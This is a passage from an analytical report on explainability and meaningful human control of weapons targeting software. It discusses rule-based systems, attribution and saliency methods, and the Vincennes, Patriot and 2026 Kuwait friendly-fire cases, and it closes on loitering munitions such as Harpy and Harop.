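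Clancey also found that doctors often could not justify rules they believed and followed, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. If a defence ministry asks for the reason behind a threshold ten years after a programmer chose it, it may get a plausible story rather than the real reason. The ministry would do better to require the reason when the programmer chooses the threshold.

A recorded reason does not prove that a rule is correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) gave up his earlier view of justifications as objective documentation. He called them "design rationale" instead, meaning a record of what went wrong when the previous version was used. For the descent condition, an engineer could act on a record showing, for example, that an earlier version fired at friendly jets in level flight and that the new one misses missiles that skim the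 sea.

### Are rule-based systems explainable by nature?

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) calls early expert systems "inherently explainable" because people could trace a conclusion back through the rules. ARI similarly calls the logic of Aegis and Patriot "retrospectively legible". Both descriptions refer to the steps that led to an output, but MYCIN's history suggests that these steps are often not enough. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, reports that early expert systems failed to win over expert users, who did not understand the reasoning behind the recommendations.

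A program's steps become hard to follow as it grows. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) notes that nobody would find a decision tree with 5,000 nodes as easy to interpret as one with five. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. The invented five-number model, for example, is easier to read than 10,000 rules would be.

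Rules also affect one another. Suppose programmers put a new rule ahead of the four conditions, so that the computer labels any object on a registered civil flight path "airliner" and checks the four conditions only for other objects. The trace above no longer fully explains the label "missile", because the same four measurements on a civil flight path would have produced "airliner". *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) works through a similar case and concludes that an explanation must include why the earlier rules did not apply. A record of failed rules, like the one MYCIN kept, would help with this.

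An engineer working with hundreds of ordered rules may want a short list of facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are, and that includes no unnecessary facts. According to *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025), finding such a list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every long set of rules. A person working by hand generally can't do it, even if they can see all the code.

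Rules still have an advantage over neural networks. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves, under standard assumptions, that several questions of this kind are easier to answer for a family of models that includes decision trees than for neural networks. But the proof compares whole classes of model, so these questions could still be harder to answer for a weapon with a huge set of rules than for one with a tiny network.

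Size also made expert systems hard to understand in practice. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) attributes the gap between what expert systems did and what their users understood to the number of rules and the opaque way in which programs selected them. Developers responded with explanations as a dialogue, in which the user could keep asking "what", "why" and "how". Such a dialogue takes too long for an operator with a missile seconds away, although an investigator would have time for it.

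Finally, readable code helps only people who are allowed to read it. Armed forces have good reason to keep thresholds and stored signals secret from their enemies, so a report to an ally about the friendly jet might omit the numbers that determined what happened to it. A contractor may also own the code. A ministry that bought a weapon without the right to inspect its software would depend on the contractor to interpret the trace, even when the contractor's own mistake was the likely cause. Secrecy and ownership limit access to a trained model's weights and data in the same way.

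Rule-based systems are inherently explainable only in the narrow sense that someone with the code, a complete trace and enough time can reconstruct the steps. Any further explanation depends on what the designers documented and whom the owner gives access to the system.

### Feature attribution

The counterpart of a trace for a trained model would be a list of every multiplication and addition. Engineers can record one, but they would learn almost nothing from it for a large network. They instead use feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output.

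This works perfectly with the invented five-number model. The friendly jet scores 3.5 and the airliner −6.96. An engineer can find how much speed contributed to the difference by multiplying the difference in speed, 80 metres per second, by the weight of 0.02, which gives 1.6. The last column shows the same calculation with the diving missile as the baseline for comparison.

| Measurement | Jet compared with airliner | Jet compared with diving missile |
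|---|---|---|
| Speed | +1.60 | −7.60 |
| Descent | +1.86 | −3.90 |
| No valid reply | +3.00 | 0 |
| Seeker-band emission | +4.00 | 0 |
| Total difference in score | +10.46 | −11.50 |

Both columns are correct, but they leave different impressions. Compared with the airliner, the jet's radar is the largest reason it looks like a missile, though it accounts for less than half of the difference. Compared with the missile, the jet's radar and missing reply contribute nothing. An operator who sees only one column and isn't told the baseline could easily misread it.

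Neural networks cause a worse problem, because their output can rise and then fall as an input increases. Suppose a network's score rises as speed goes from 240 to 400 metres per second, then falls back to its starting value at 560. The airliner, at 240, and an otherwise identical object at 560 get the same score, so an attribution method whose numbers must add up to the difference between the scores gives speed a zero. An engineer might conclude that speed does not matter, although an object flying slightly slower than 560 would get a higher score.

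Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common attribution methods. Someone who uses only these methods to predict how a reasonably complex neural network's output would respond to a change in an input cannot count on doing better than random guessing. The theorem does not apply to linear models, which is why the table above is reliable. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times with altered inputs.

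### Saliency maps and faithfulness

For images, engineers usually show attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most. Even a reassuring map, such as one that highlights the tank in a photograph, may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect what the model computed.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from networks with random weights. With some methods, the maps hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using the model. Such a method could outline the tank even if the classifier had relied on the grass.

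Researchers can test the faithfulness of an explanation map by removing the parts of the image it highlights and measuring how fast the model's confidence drops, but the result depends on how those parts are removed. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared several methods of making these maps on a classifier of breast scans, using a score that is lower when confidence drops faster. When the highlighted patches were replaced with black, the best method scored 0.346, only slightly better than the 0.355 for a random choice of patches. When the model was made to ignore the patches altogether, the best methods scored 0.336, much better than the 0.512 for a random choice.

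The classifier was right only 57 per cent of the time, so the ranking of methods may differ for better models, but the choice of test is likely to matter for those too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several measures of faithfulness that are not equivalent. For one of them, testers check whether the attributions add up to the change in output, so any method that makes them add up by design passes, and the misleading zero for speed would pass too.

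### What recent research offers for targeting

Armed forces have long wanted software that recognises vehicles in radar images. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) notes that deep-learning methods for this task are still not fully interpretable, and proposes a classifier that bases its output on physical features of the radar echo. Most recent work instead studies ordinary networks, through either their inputs and outputs or their internal workings.

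Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, studied networks from the outside, by changing the images and measuring accuracy. One experiment repeated a known test on MSTAR, a public collection of radar images of ten military vehicles. A network trained and tested on the full images was right 99.1 per cent of the time. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and retrained the network, it still identified 73.3 per cent of the vehicles from a thin frame of background. Guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time.

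This result shows that the background reveals which vehicle is in the image, but not that a network trained on full images uses the background. Shaya cites an earlier study that tested this more directly. Removing the background from the images cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as much as removing the vehicle did. Most of Shaya's experiments used a newer collection of images of civilian vehicles. In one of these experiments, Shaya trained networks on simple scenes and tested them on cluttered ones. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent with the full images and 30.8 per cent with the vehicle alone, so the background misled the networks in this test.

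For an engineer, this is one of the most useful explanations because it predicts when the classifier will fail and suggests what to change. It came from testing a precise question with altered images, without examining the network's internals, much as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Saliency maps can help engineers find the question to test. In another study that Shaya cites, they highlighted the background for six of the ten vehicles.

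Researchers have made less progress in explaining how image classifiers work internally. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then look for features that match something a person would recognise. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied this method to a classifier that identified 70 families of aircraft with 92.2 per cent accuracy. Some features matched landing gear, cabin windows or the struts of biplanes, but none matched a single part cleanly.

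Sharma tested eight of these features in two ways. Blurring the part of the picture around a feature changed the classifier's label in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 4.5 per cent for random areas of the same size. Switching the feature off inside the network never changed the label. The features were therefore good at showing where the evidence was, but no single one decided the label. If a targeting screen displayed "landing gear" as the reason for a label, it would mislead operators about how the classifier worked. Eight hand-picked features are a small sample, and switching off whole groups might have had more effect.

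It is also unclear how to tell a good feature from a bad one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values and got an interpretability score of 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures for image models do not correlate with one another. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as a bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features responded. Their measures reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones, while the existing measures they tried did not.

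Other researchers try to follow how early features in a network influence later ones. They began with language models, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) extends the idea to image models. If this succeeds, engineers might get something closer to a trace. For now, they can use interpretability tools to look for weaknesses in a classifier before fielding it, but these tools cannot reliably list the reasons for a single identification in combat.

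### What an explainability clause would have to say

Directive 3000.09 calls for technologies that are "explainable by relevant personnel", and the UN draft called for an understanding of a weapon's capabilities and limitations. The maker of the four rules could claim to meet the directive's wording by handing over a trace of how the rules labelled the friendly jet a missile. The maker of a neural network could make the same claim with an untested saliency map.

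According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), which deals with software in general, an explainability requirement has to specify who needs the explanation, in what context, in what form, in how much detail, and how someone will check it. A clause that applies this to weapons could demand the following.

| Who and when | From hand-written rules | From a trained model | Check before acceptance |
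|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, before fielding and at every change | The reason and source for each threshold and for the order of the rules | The reasons for the choice of data, labels and cutoff, and tests for shortcuts such as the background | An outside engineer uses the records to predict the effect of a change |
| Operator, during an engagement | The few measurements that matter most, and known causes of a false label | The model's probability, known causes of a false label, and a warning about unfamiliar input | Crews try to spot wrong labels in the time they would really have |
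| Investigator, afterwards | The inputs, the software version and the result of every condition | The inputs, the exact weights, the score and the cutoff | A rerun of the recorded inputs produces the same label |

A hybrid weapon would need everything in both columns, plus a record of what the classifier passed to the rules. If the maker of a trained model supplies attributions or saliency maps, the clause should also require evidence that they are faithful and a description of how this was tested.

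A secret system can still meet the investigator's part of the clause. A government could keep the code and weights from the public but let cleared investigators run the exact version on altered inputs. They could then test what the weapon would have done if the jet had replied, whether it used rules or a trained model. The government would have to write this access into the purchase contract, because a contractor has little reason to grant it after an accident.

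The operator's part is the hardest to write, and only trials with crews can show whether a display helps. For the friendly jet, "missile, four of four conditions met" would be a faithful explanation, but it would probably make the crew more confident in the wrong classification. "No reply, may be a faulty transponder, check flight plans" is less complete, but it directs the crew to information the computer does not have.

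## What air-defence accident investigations found

Crews operating Aegis and Patriot have shot down an airliner and several friendly jets. As far as outsiders can tell, both systems ran largely on hand-written rules. Investigators later reconstructed what the computers did, what the crews believed and how long they had to decide. Their findings are some of the best evidence on how well people supervise a rule-based weapon in combat.

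### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner had taken off at 10:17 that morning from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show it climbing steadily on an almost constant heading. Its transponder kept sending Mode III replies, which both civil and military aircraft use.

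However, some sailors in the ship's combat information centre, the room from which officers direct the air defence, reported a Mode II reply, a military signal, from the first contact. They associated its code with Iranian F-14 fighters. The fact-checking site Snopes notes that every console showed Mode III and none showed Mode II. A likely explanation is that an operator had pointed the identification query at Bandar Abbas and left it there as the airliner flew on, so a military aircraft on the ground answered.

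The crew also called the aircraft four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civil one, and took the silence as hostile. They did not try the air traffic control frequencies, where an airline pilot would most likely have answered. Captain Will Rogers III then ordered the launch of two missiles. Seconds earlier, the crew of another American warship, USS Sides, had judged the same aircraft to be non-hostile.

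Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first publicly described the Iranian Airbus in terms that fitted an attacking fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation contradicted that description on several points. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares the two accounts on those points.

| | Crowe's first account | Fogarty's findings |
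|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | Outside the civil air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the leaked conclusion that sailors under stress had misread the radar data and passed their mistakes on to the captain. But nobody was punished. Fogarty declined to blame the captain and crew. In a memorandum released with the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the Pentagon told Central Command, which oversees US forces in the region, to withdraw an administrative censure it had reported.

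The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays that show approaching targets. If the displays needed changing, the sailors were probably not the only problem. Even when a computer has the correct altitude, a tired sailor may still have to work out from a string of numbers whether an aircraft is climbing or diving.

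A person gave the order to fire in this attack, as Article 36 would later demand, and had accurate information within reach. The crew believed one another's reports over what the consoles showed, so they did not trust the machine too much. A rule that a human must approve each engagement would therefore not have saved the airliner, but a display that made "climbing" and "Mode III" impossible to miss might have done so.

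### Patriot and the British Tornado

Fifteen years later, Patriot crews made nearly the opposite mistake. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the system's two firing modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the crew but cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

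A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at much lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a computer is more likely to confuse one object with another. The Army therefore told crews at first not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scuds because people could not handle the details of a ballistic missile engagement quickly enough. Despite the failure at Dhahran, the Army came home confident in the automatic mode. Some crews described close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot had not shot any down.

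In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules of engagement allowed the battery to fire at such a missile in self-defence.

The UK Ministry of Defence's own inquiry, published in summary in 2004, found that the Tornado had not answered the battery's identification signals, probably because the aircraft's equipment had lost power. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal. The classification rules were another cause. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, and the board thought they should have been much narrower and fitted to the threat from Iraq.

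The computer in the hypothetical air-defence example mislabels the friendly jet in much the same way. A requirement to explain the evidence for each threshold would have applied to Patriot's rules too, because someone had to decide which missiles those rules should cover and included too many.

Sources disagree on how long the crew had. The British summary gives about one minute and adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The crew could have made a radio call in a minute, but in less than 10 seconds they could have done little except accept or reject the label on the screen. If the British figure is right, the crew fired despite having far more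 than the five seconds that ARI proposes as a legal minimum.

### Patriot and the US Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any further launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to "ready".

Within days, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track, which the computer reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion level, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. But the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either had not known about the mode or had forgotten it.

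The interceptor switched on its onboard seeker as it neared the predicted position of a ballistic missile. There was no ballistic missile there, and the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed the pilot.

In 2007 Hawley described this as a misclassification of the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, but according to the later, more detailed account, the computer never assessed the F/A-18. Better rules for telling jets from missiles would not have helped, because the track did not come from a jet. A full explanation of the label "ballistic missile" would have described the speed and path of an object that did not exist. To catch the error, the crew would have needed a warning of radar interference or a second sensor.

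This case is the clearest evidence that a rule-based weapon can make human supervision ineffective. The launchers, the automatic mode and the seeker all appear to have worked as designed. The commanders had added a safeguard for human judgement, but under the existing rules, removing it triggered a launch. The weapon would fire if it was in automatic mode, a target was present and a launcher was ready. That rule fits on one line and is easy to understand at a desk, but the director had to remember it while apparently under missile attack.

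An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the director, arguing that there was enough evidence after launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley called this hindsight bias and thought the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The objection is fair, because the board could study the evidence for as long as it liked and already knew there had been no ballistic missile.

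The Air Force then barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask for permission. Hawley notes that, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

### How the Army arrived at 18 per cent

Army researchers reported that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the 2003 war were friendly fire. Hawley counted 11 engagements by US units during the main combat phase. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, which account for the 18 per cent, were against the Tornado and the F/A-18. In 2017 Hawley called all 11 "ballistic missile engagements", but the 2007 count is more precise, since the computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, not a ballistic one.

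Measured as a classifier, Patriot and its crews together had a precision of 82 per cent, meaning that 82 per cent of the objects they fired at were real missiles. Such low precision is a serious failing for a weapon that fires at crewed aircraft. But the figure covers only labels that led to a launch, so if the computer mislabelled 50 other aircraft and the crews held fire each time, it would not include those errors.

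The rate is far lower if the denominator is the number of friendly flights. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, put coalition flights during the campaign at about 41,000 in the unclassified summary of its Patriot study. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about 0.005 per cent. Both percentages are correct, but a commander who has just seen the label "missile" should worry more about the 18 per cent, while a pilot planning a flight would care more about the 0.005 per cent. Many of the 41,000 flights probably never came near a Patriot battery, however.

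Eleven engagements are also too few to estimate the friendly-fire rate precisely. Even if they were a random sample of all possible engagements, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not a random sample, because all of them came from one short campaign in 2003 with the same software, and the second shootdown happened under procedures that the Army had introduced because of the first. The 2003 rate is therefore of little use for predicting the rate in a future war.

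It also cannot show whether a trained classifier would have been safer, because no such classifier processed the same objects. One trained on many recordings of friendly jets might have recognised the Tornado, or it might equally have learned to classify descending objects without a valid reply as missiles. The false ballistic missile could have misled either kind of software.

### Hawley's explanation

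In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and colleagues at the laboratory spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiries, interviewing people and watching crews train. They traced the shootdowns to decisions the Army and its contractors had made many years earlier.

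The first cause in their account is "undisciplined automation". Designers automated as much as they could and left the operators to handle whatever the computer could not. During design and testing, they paid little attention to what those remaining tasks were or whether people could do them. Crews had gone from operating a weapon to supervising one, but the Army still trained and selected them largely as before.

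A series of operational tests had also shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crew training and procedures did not mention it. Robustness testing had therefore found the fault before it killed anyone. A requirement to test rules or trained models is of little use unless someone must then fix the faults or warn crews about them.

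The Army's apparent success against Scuds in 1991 had encouraged a culture that Hawley summarises as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Instructors taught rote drills, and commanders often gave key posts to inexperienced soldiers. Hawley calls the result "automation misuse", in which crews accepted the computer's recommendations uncritically. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

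Hawley had set out the dangers of automated air defence in an unpublished paper in 1992, so this explanation does not rest only on hindsight. An officer from the Army's investigating team later said that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions independently, which matters because an author whose warnings were ignored may see later accidents as confirmation. The Board recommended giving operators more awareness and control, and training them on confusing scenarios with events they had not been briefed on.

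Hawley's causes explain why the crews missed the errors better than they explain why the errors occurred. Crews with the same training and culture also carried out the nine successful engagements. The Tornado was lost after its identification equipment failed and overly broad rules labelled it a missile, and the F/A-18 was lost after radar interference. Better training would not have removed these faults, though it might have kept some of them from leading to a launch.

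In 2006 the Army tested a new command post and a major software upgrade that addressed many of the problems from the war. Friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that led to them were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had not reached their training goals, so nobody could tell how much of the trouble came from the software and how much from the crews. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

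### Army and Navy practice

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the US Army and Navy supervised air-defence systems that they automated at roughly the same time. According to the paper, the Army's design and training encouraged crews to trust Patriot, while the Navy built its use of Aegis around the judgement of trained officers. The software in both systems was largely hand-coded, so the contrast suggests that an organisation's habits affect safety at least as much as programming technique does.

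The Army borrowed from the Navy after 2003, and in 2006 it tested a new command post that resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. By then, many in the Army accepted that "two people inside a van" could no longer run engagements on their own. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Army Patriot units were not what researchers call high-reliability organisations. These organisations, such as nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, handle dangerous and unpredictable work with few accidents.

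But the Navy has had serious failures too. The crew of the Vincennes, an Aegis ship with a full combat information centre, killed nearly a hundred times as many people as the two Patriot shootdowns did. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea while trying to intercept missiles from Yemen's Houthi movement. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that a command investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, close to the failings that Hawley described in the Army.

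The services are also hard to compare fairly. A cruiser's captain has a large staff and usually stays with the ship for a long time, whereas a Patriot battery has a small crew in a shelter, and the two face different mixes of targets. The comparison can suggest practices worth copying, such as larger crews and deeper training, but there have been too few accidents on either side to estimate how many these practices would prevent.

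### The distance between users and programmers

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces the cause further back, to the software's development. He argues that military software becomes dangerous when its users have too little contact with the contractors who write it. Crews know which displays confuse them and which situations the programmers failed to anticipate, but if contractors hear from them only after the design is fixed, the weapon enters service with those faults.

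Hawley's evidence partly supports this. *Patriot Wars* criticises an "irreversible waterfall" in which the Pentagon writes detailed requirements first, then develops, tests and fields the system. In the F/A-18 case, a few hours of practice with real crews might have shown that people would say "ready" without meaning "fire". A programmer could then have added a separate command for each.

However, distance is only part of the explanation. Operational tests had already exposed the misclassifications, so people who could have acted on the fault knew about it. Users also became less insistent after 1991 because they believed that Patriot had performed well. Information could travel quickly when the Army wanted to hit more Scuds, as the repeated software changes during the Gulf War showed, but it travelled slowly when it concerned the risk to friendly aircraft, which seems to reflect priorities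 more than distance.

Ding's argument applies to both kinds of software, but a long delay between user and contractor could do more harm with a trained model. Engineers usually need more time to correct a model than to rewrite a rule.

### Has air defence lowered the standard of human control?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts use air defence to argue that decades of automation have gradually lowered the standard of human control that governments accept. Each upgrade takes over another of the operator's tasks, but officials still describe the result as human control, so the next weapon can meet a weaker standard.

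Hawley describes something similar from inside the US Army. For about 20 years, automated air defences had to operate under "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. Decision makers confidently declared that a weapon met this requirement, even when that control was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

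In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) called for "meaningful human oversight", meaning supervision that is "actual and not theoretical or abstract". They defined positive human control as a firing decision based on conscious problem solving rather than uncritical agreement with the machine. They were writing about the hand-coded Patriot, seven years before Article 36 brought meaningful human control to the UN, so the requirement was never only a response to machine learning.

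The accidents also tightened control for a time, which is evidence against a steady decline in human control. The Air Force took over decisions to fire, and the Army began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its labels. Bode and Watts could answer that these changes were a response to disaster, and that the basic arrangement of a few people watching a very fast computer remained. Directive 3000.09 supports them, because it exempts supervised defensive weapons from senior review. It treats supervision as a reason for less scrutiny, although one might have expected officials to examine that supervision more closely after the 2003 accidents.

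### Two conditions for meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions that together are stricter than requiring an operator to be present. The first, "tracking", requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that matter to those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires its actions to be traceable to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

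Tracking failed in both Patriot cases because the computer did not respond to the relevant human reasons. In the Tornado case, the relevant reason was that nobody wanted to shoot down an ally. The computer responded instead to the jet's flight path and missing reply, which are only rough signs of an enemy missile and were misleading here. In the F/A-18 case, it responded to a target that was not there and to the position of a switch. The director's intention to get ready and wait had no effect on it.

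Tracing is harder to judge because different people held different parts of the knowledge. Testers knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army had taught the crews operating it to trust the system. On a lenient reading, the Tornado case meets the condition because someone involved between design and use understood the weapon's limits. On a stricter reading, which seems closer to the purpose of the condition, that person must also be able to act on the knowledge during the engagement or warn those who can, and nobody was able to do either. In the F/A-18 case, the director did not know or had forgotten what the order would do, so the launch does not trace to anyone who understood it at the time.

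In the Vincennes case, by contrast, the attack is easy to trace to a captain who knew that the order would launch missiles. Tracking still failed, because the ship and its crew together did not respond to the fact that the aircraft was a climbing airliner, even though the computer had recorded it.

Neither condition depends on how the software was made. Hand-written rules make tracing easier in principle, since a designer can state in advance what each rule will do. They do not make tracking easier, because a threshold responds only to what its author thought to measure. A trained classifier may respond to a wider range of signs, but its designers would find it harder to say which ones. For either kind of software, a certifier could apply the two conditions by asking crews what a given command will do in each mode, and by testing situations in which the measured signs conflict with the human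 reason.

### The Kuwait shootdowns of 2026

There are few accidents to learn from, but new ones should not be added until their causes are established. One example is the loss of three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, Washington time, during the war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that the aircraft had been "mistakenly shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses" during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

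Many people took "air defenses" to mean missiles fired from the ground, and a rumour spread that a Patriot was responsible. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* stated its lesson in the title while the investigation was still pending. The incident seemed to repeat what happened in 2003, but with three jets instead of two.

Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three (recounted in The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident*, 2026). *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes unauthenticated footage that supports the report. It shows a fighter close behind a burning F-15E, probably after firing a short-range heat-seeking missile. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable,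 but not three.

If that account is right, a pilot made the mistake at close range, and the case has no bearing on the supervision of automated air defence. It would instead show that people can misidentify aircraft with little computer involvement. However, the account is still not an official finding. In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid had confused the Kuwaitis. Binnie (2026) reported this claim in *Iran conflict 2026* and described the account of a single Kuwaiti fighter as uncorroborated.

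No investigation result appears to be public as of early December 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists the three jets as friendly-fire losses without giving a cause. CENTCOM has since reported another case. Its preliminary assessment, quoted in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026), is that a targeting error by another US aircraft led an F-16 pilot to eject on 4 December. That investigation is also open, and early accounts can be wrong. The first account of the Vincennes shootdown described the airliner as diving when it was climbing.

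## What the use of loitering munitions shows

Sailors who supervise a Phalanx gun are on board the ship it defends. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why people can judge the effects of defensive weapons like this fairly well. They know roughly where the weapon will use force, they are there to notice changes and switch it off, and its target profile is simple enough for them to understand. A loitering munition may have an equally simple target profile, but it can search an area its user cannot see, sometimes for hours.

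### How three designs choose a target

Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) developed Harpy in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy air-defence radars. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) describes how Harpy works. Before launch, the crew chooses a search area and the frequency bands of the target radars. Harpy flies to the area, circles for up to nine hours and compares the radar signals it receives with the stored bands. When a signal matches, Harpy can dive at its source without an operator's approval. If the radar goes silent, Harpy can break off the attack and resume circling.

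IAI unveiled a successor, the Harop, in 2009. It carries a camera and has a two-way radio link to an operator. According to IAI, the Harop flies by itself to a holding area and waits there. The operator then directs it to the target area, selects an object on the video and starts the attack. The operator can also abort the dive and attack again with the same munition.

Some newer drones carry a trained image model. In the simpler arrangement, called terminal guidance, an operator selects an object on the video and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if jamming cuts the radio link before impact. In the more ambitious arrangement, the software picks a target itself by searching the camera picture for anything that resembles the categories it learned in training.

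The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that a person has already defined. But a weapon meant only to hold a target can end up finding a different one during a flight. If the chosen truck drives behind trees and the software locks on to a similar truck on the other side, the drone has a new target that nobody approved.

### Why a complete specification is not enough

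In simplified form, Harpy's rule is to dive at any signal within the chosen area that falls in a stored frequency band, and to resume circling if the signal stops. The rule is easy to test and explain, but the user still cannot know which radar will come on, or when.

The rule also doesn't specify who owns the radar or what is next to it. The signal is the same if a neighbouring country has bought the same model or the enemy has parked its radar beside a clinic.

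A radar signal is nevertheless a fairly safe target profile. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces a 2021 Verge article with comments from the drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn. He remarks that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack, whereas an image model might mistake the child for a soldier. Harpy is therefore unlikely to aim at a passer-by, though it can still kill one who is near the radar.

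According to the ICRC, the law requires commanders to make sure that any strike an autonomous weapon could make would be lawful, anywhere in its area of operation and for as long as it is active. They also have to allow for foreseeable changes between activation and strike. A commander who launches Harpy has to consider every matching radar that might come on in the next nine hours, while a Harop operator can look at one object and decide.

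### How many unintended matches to expect

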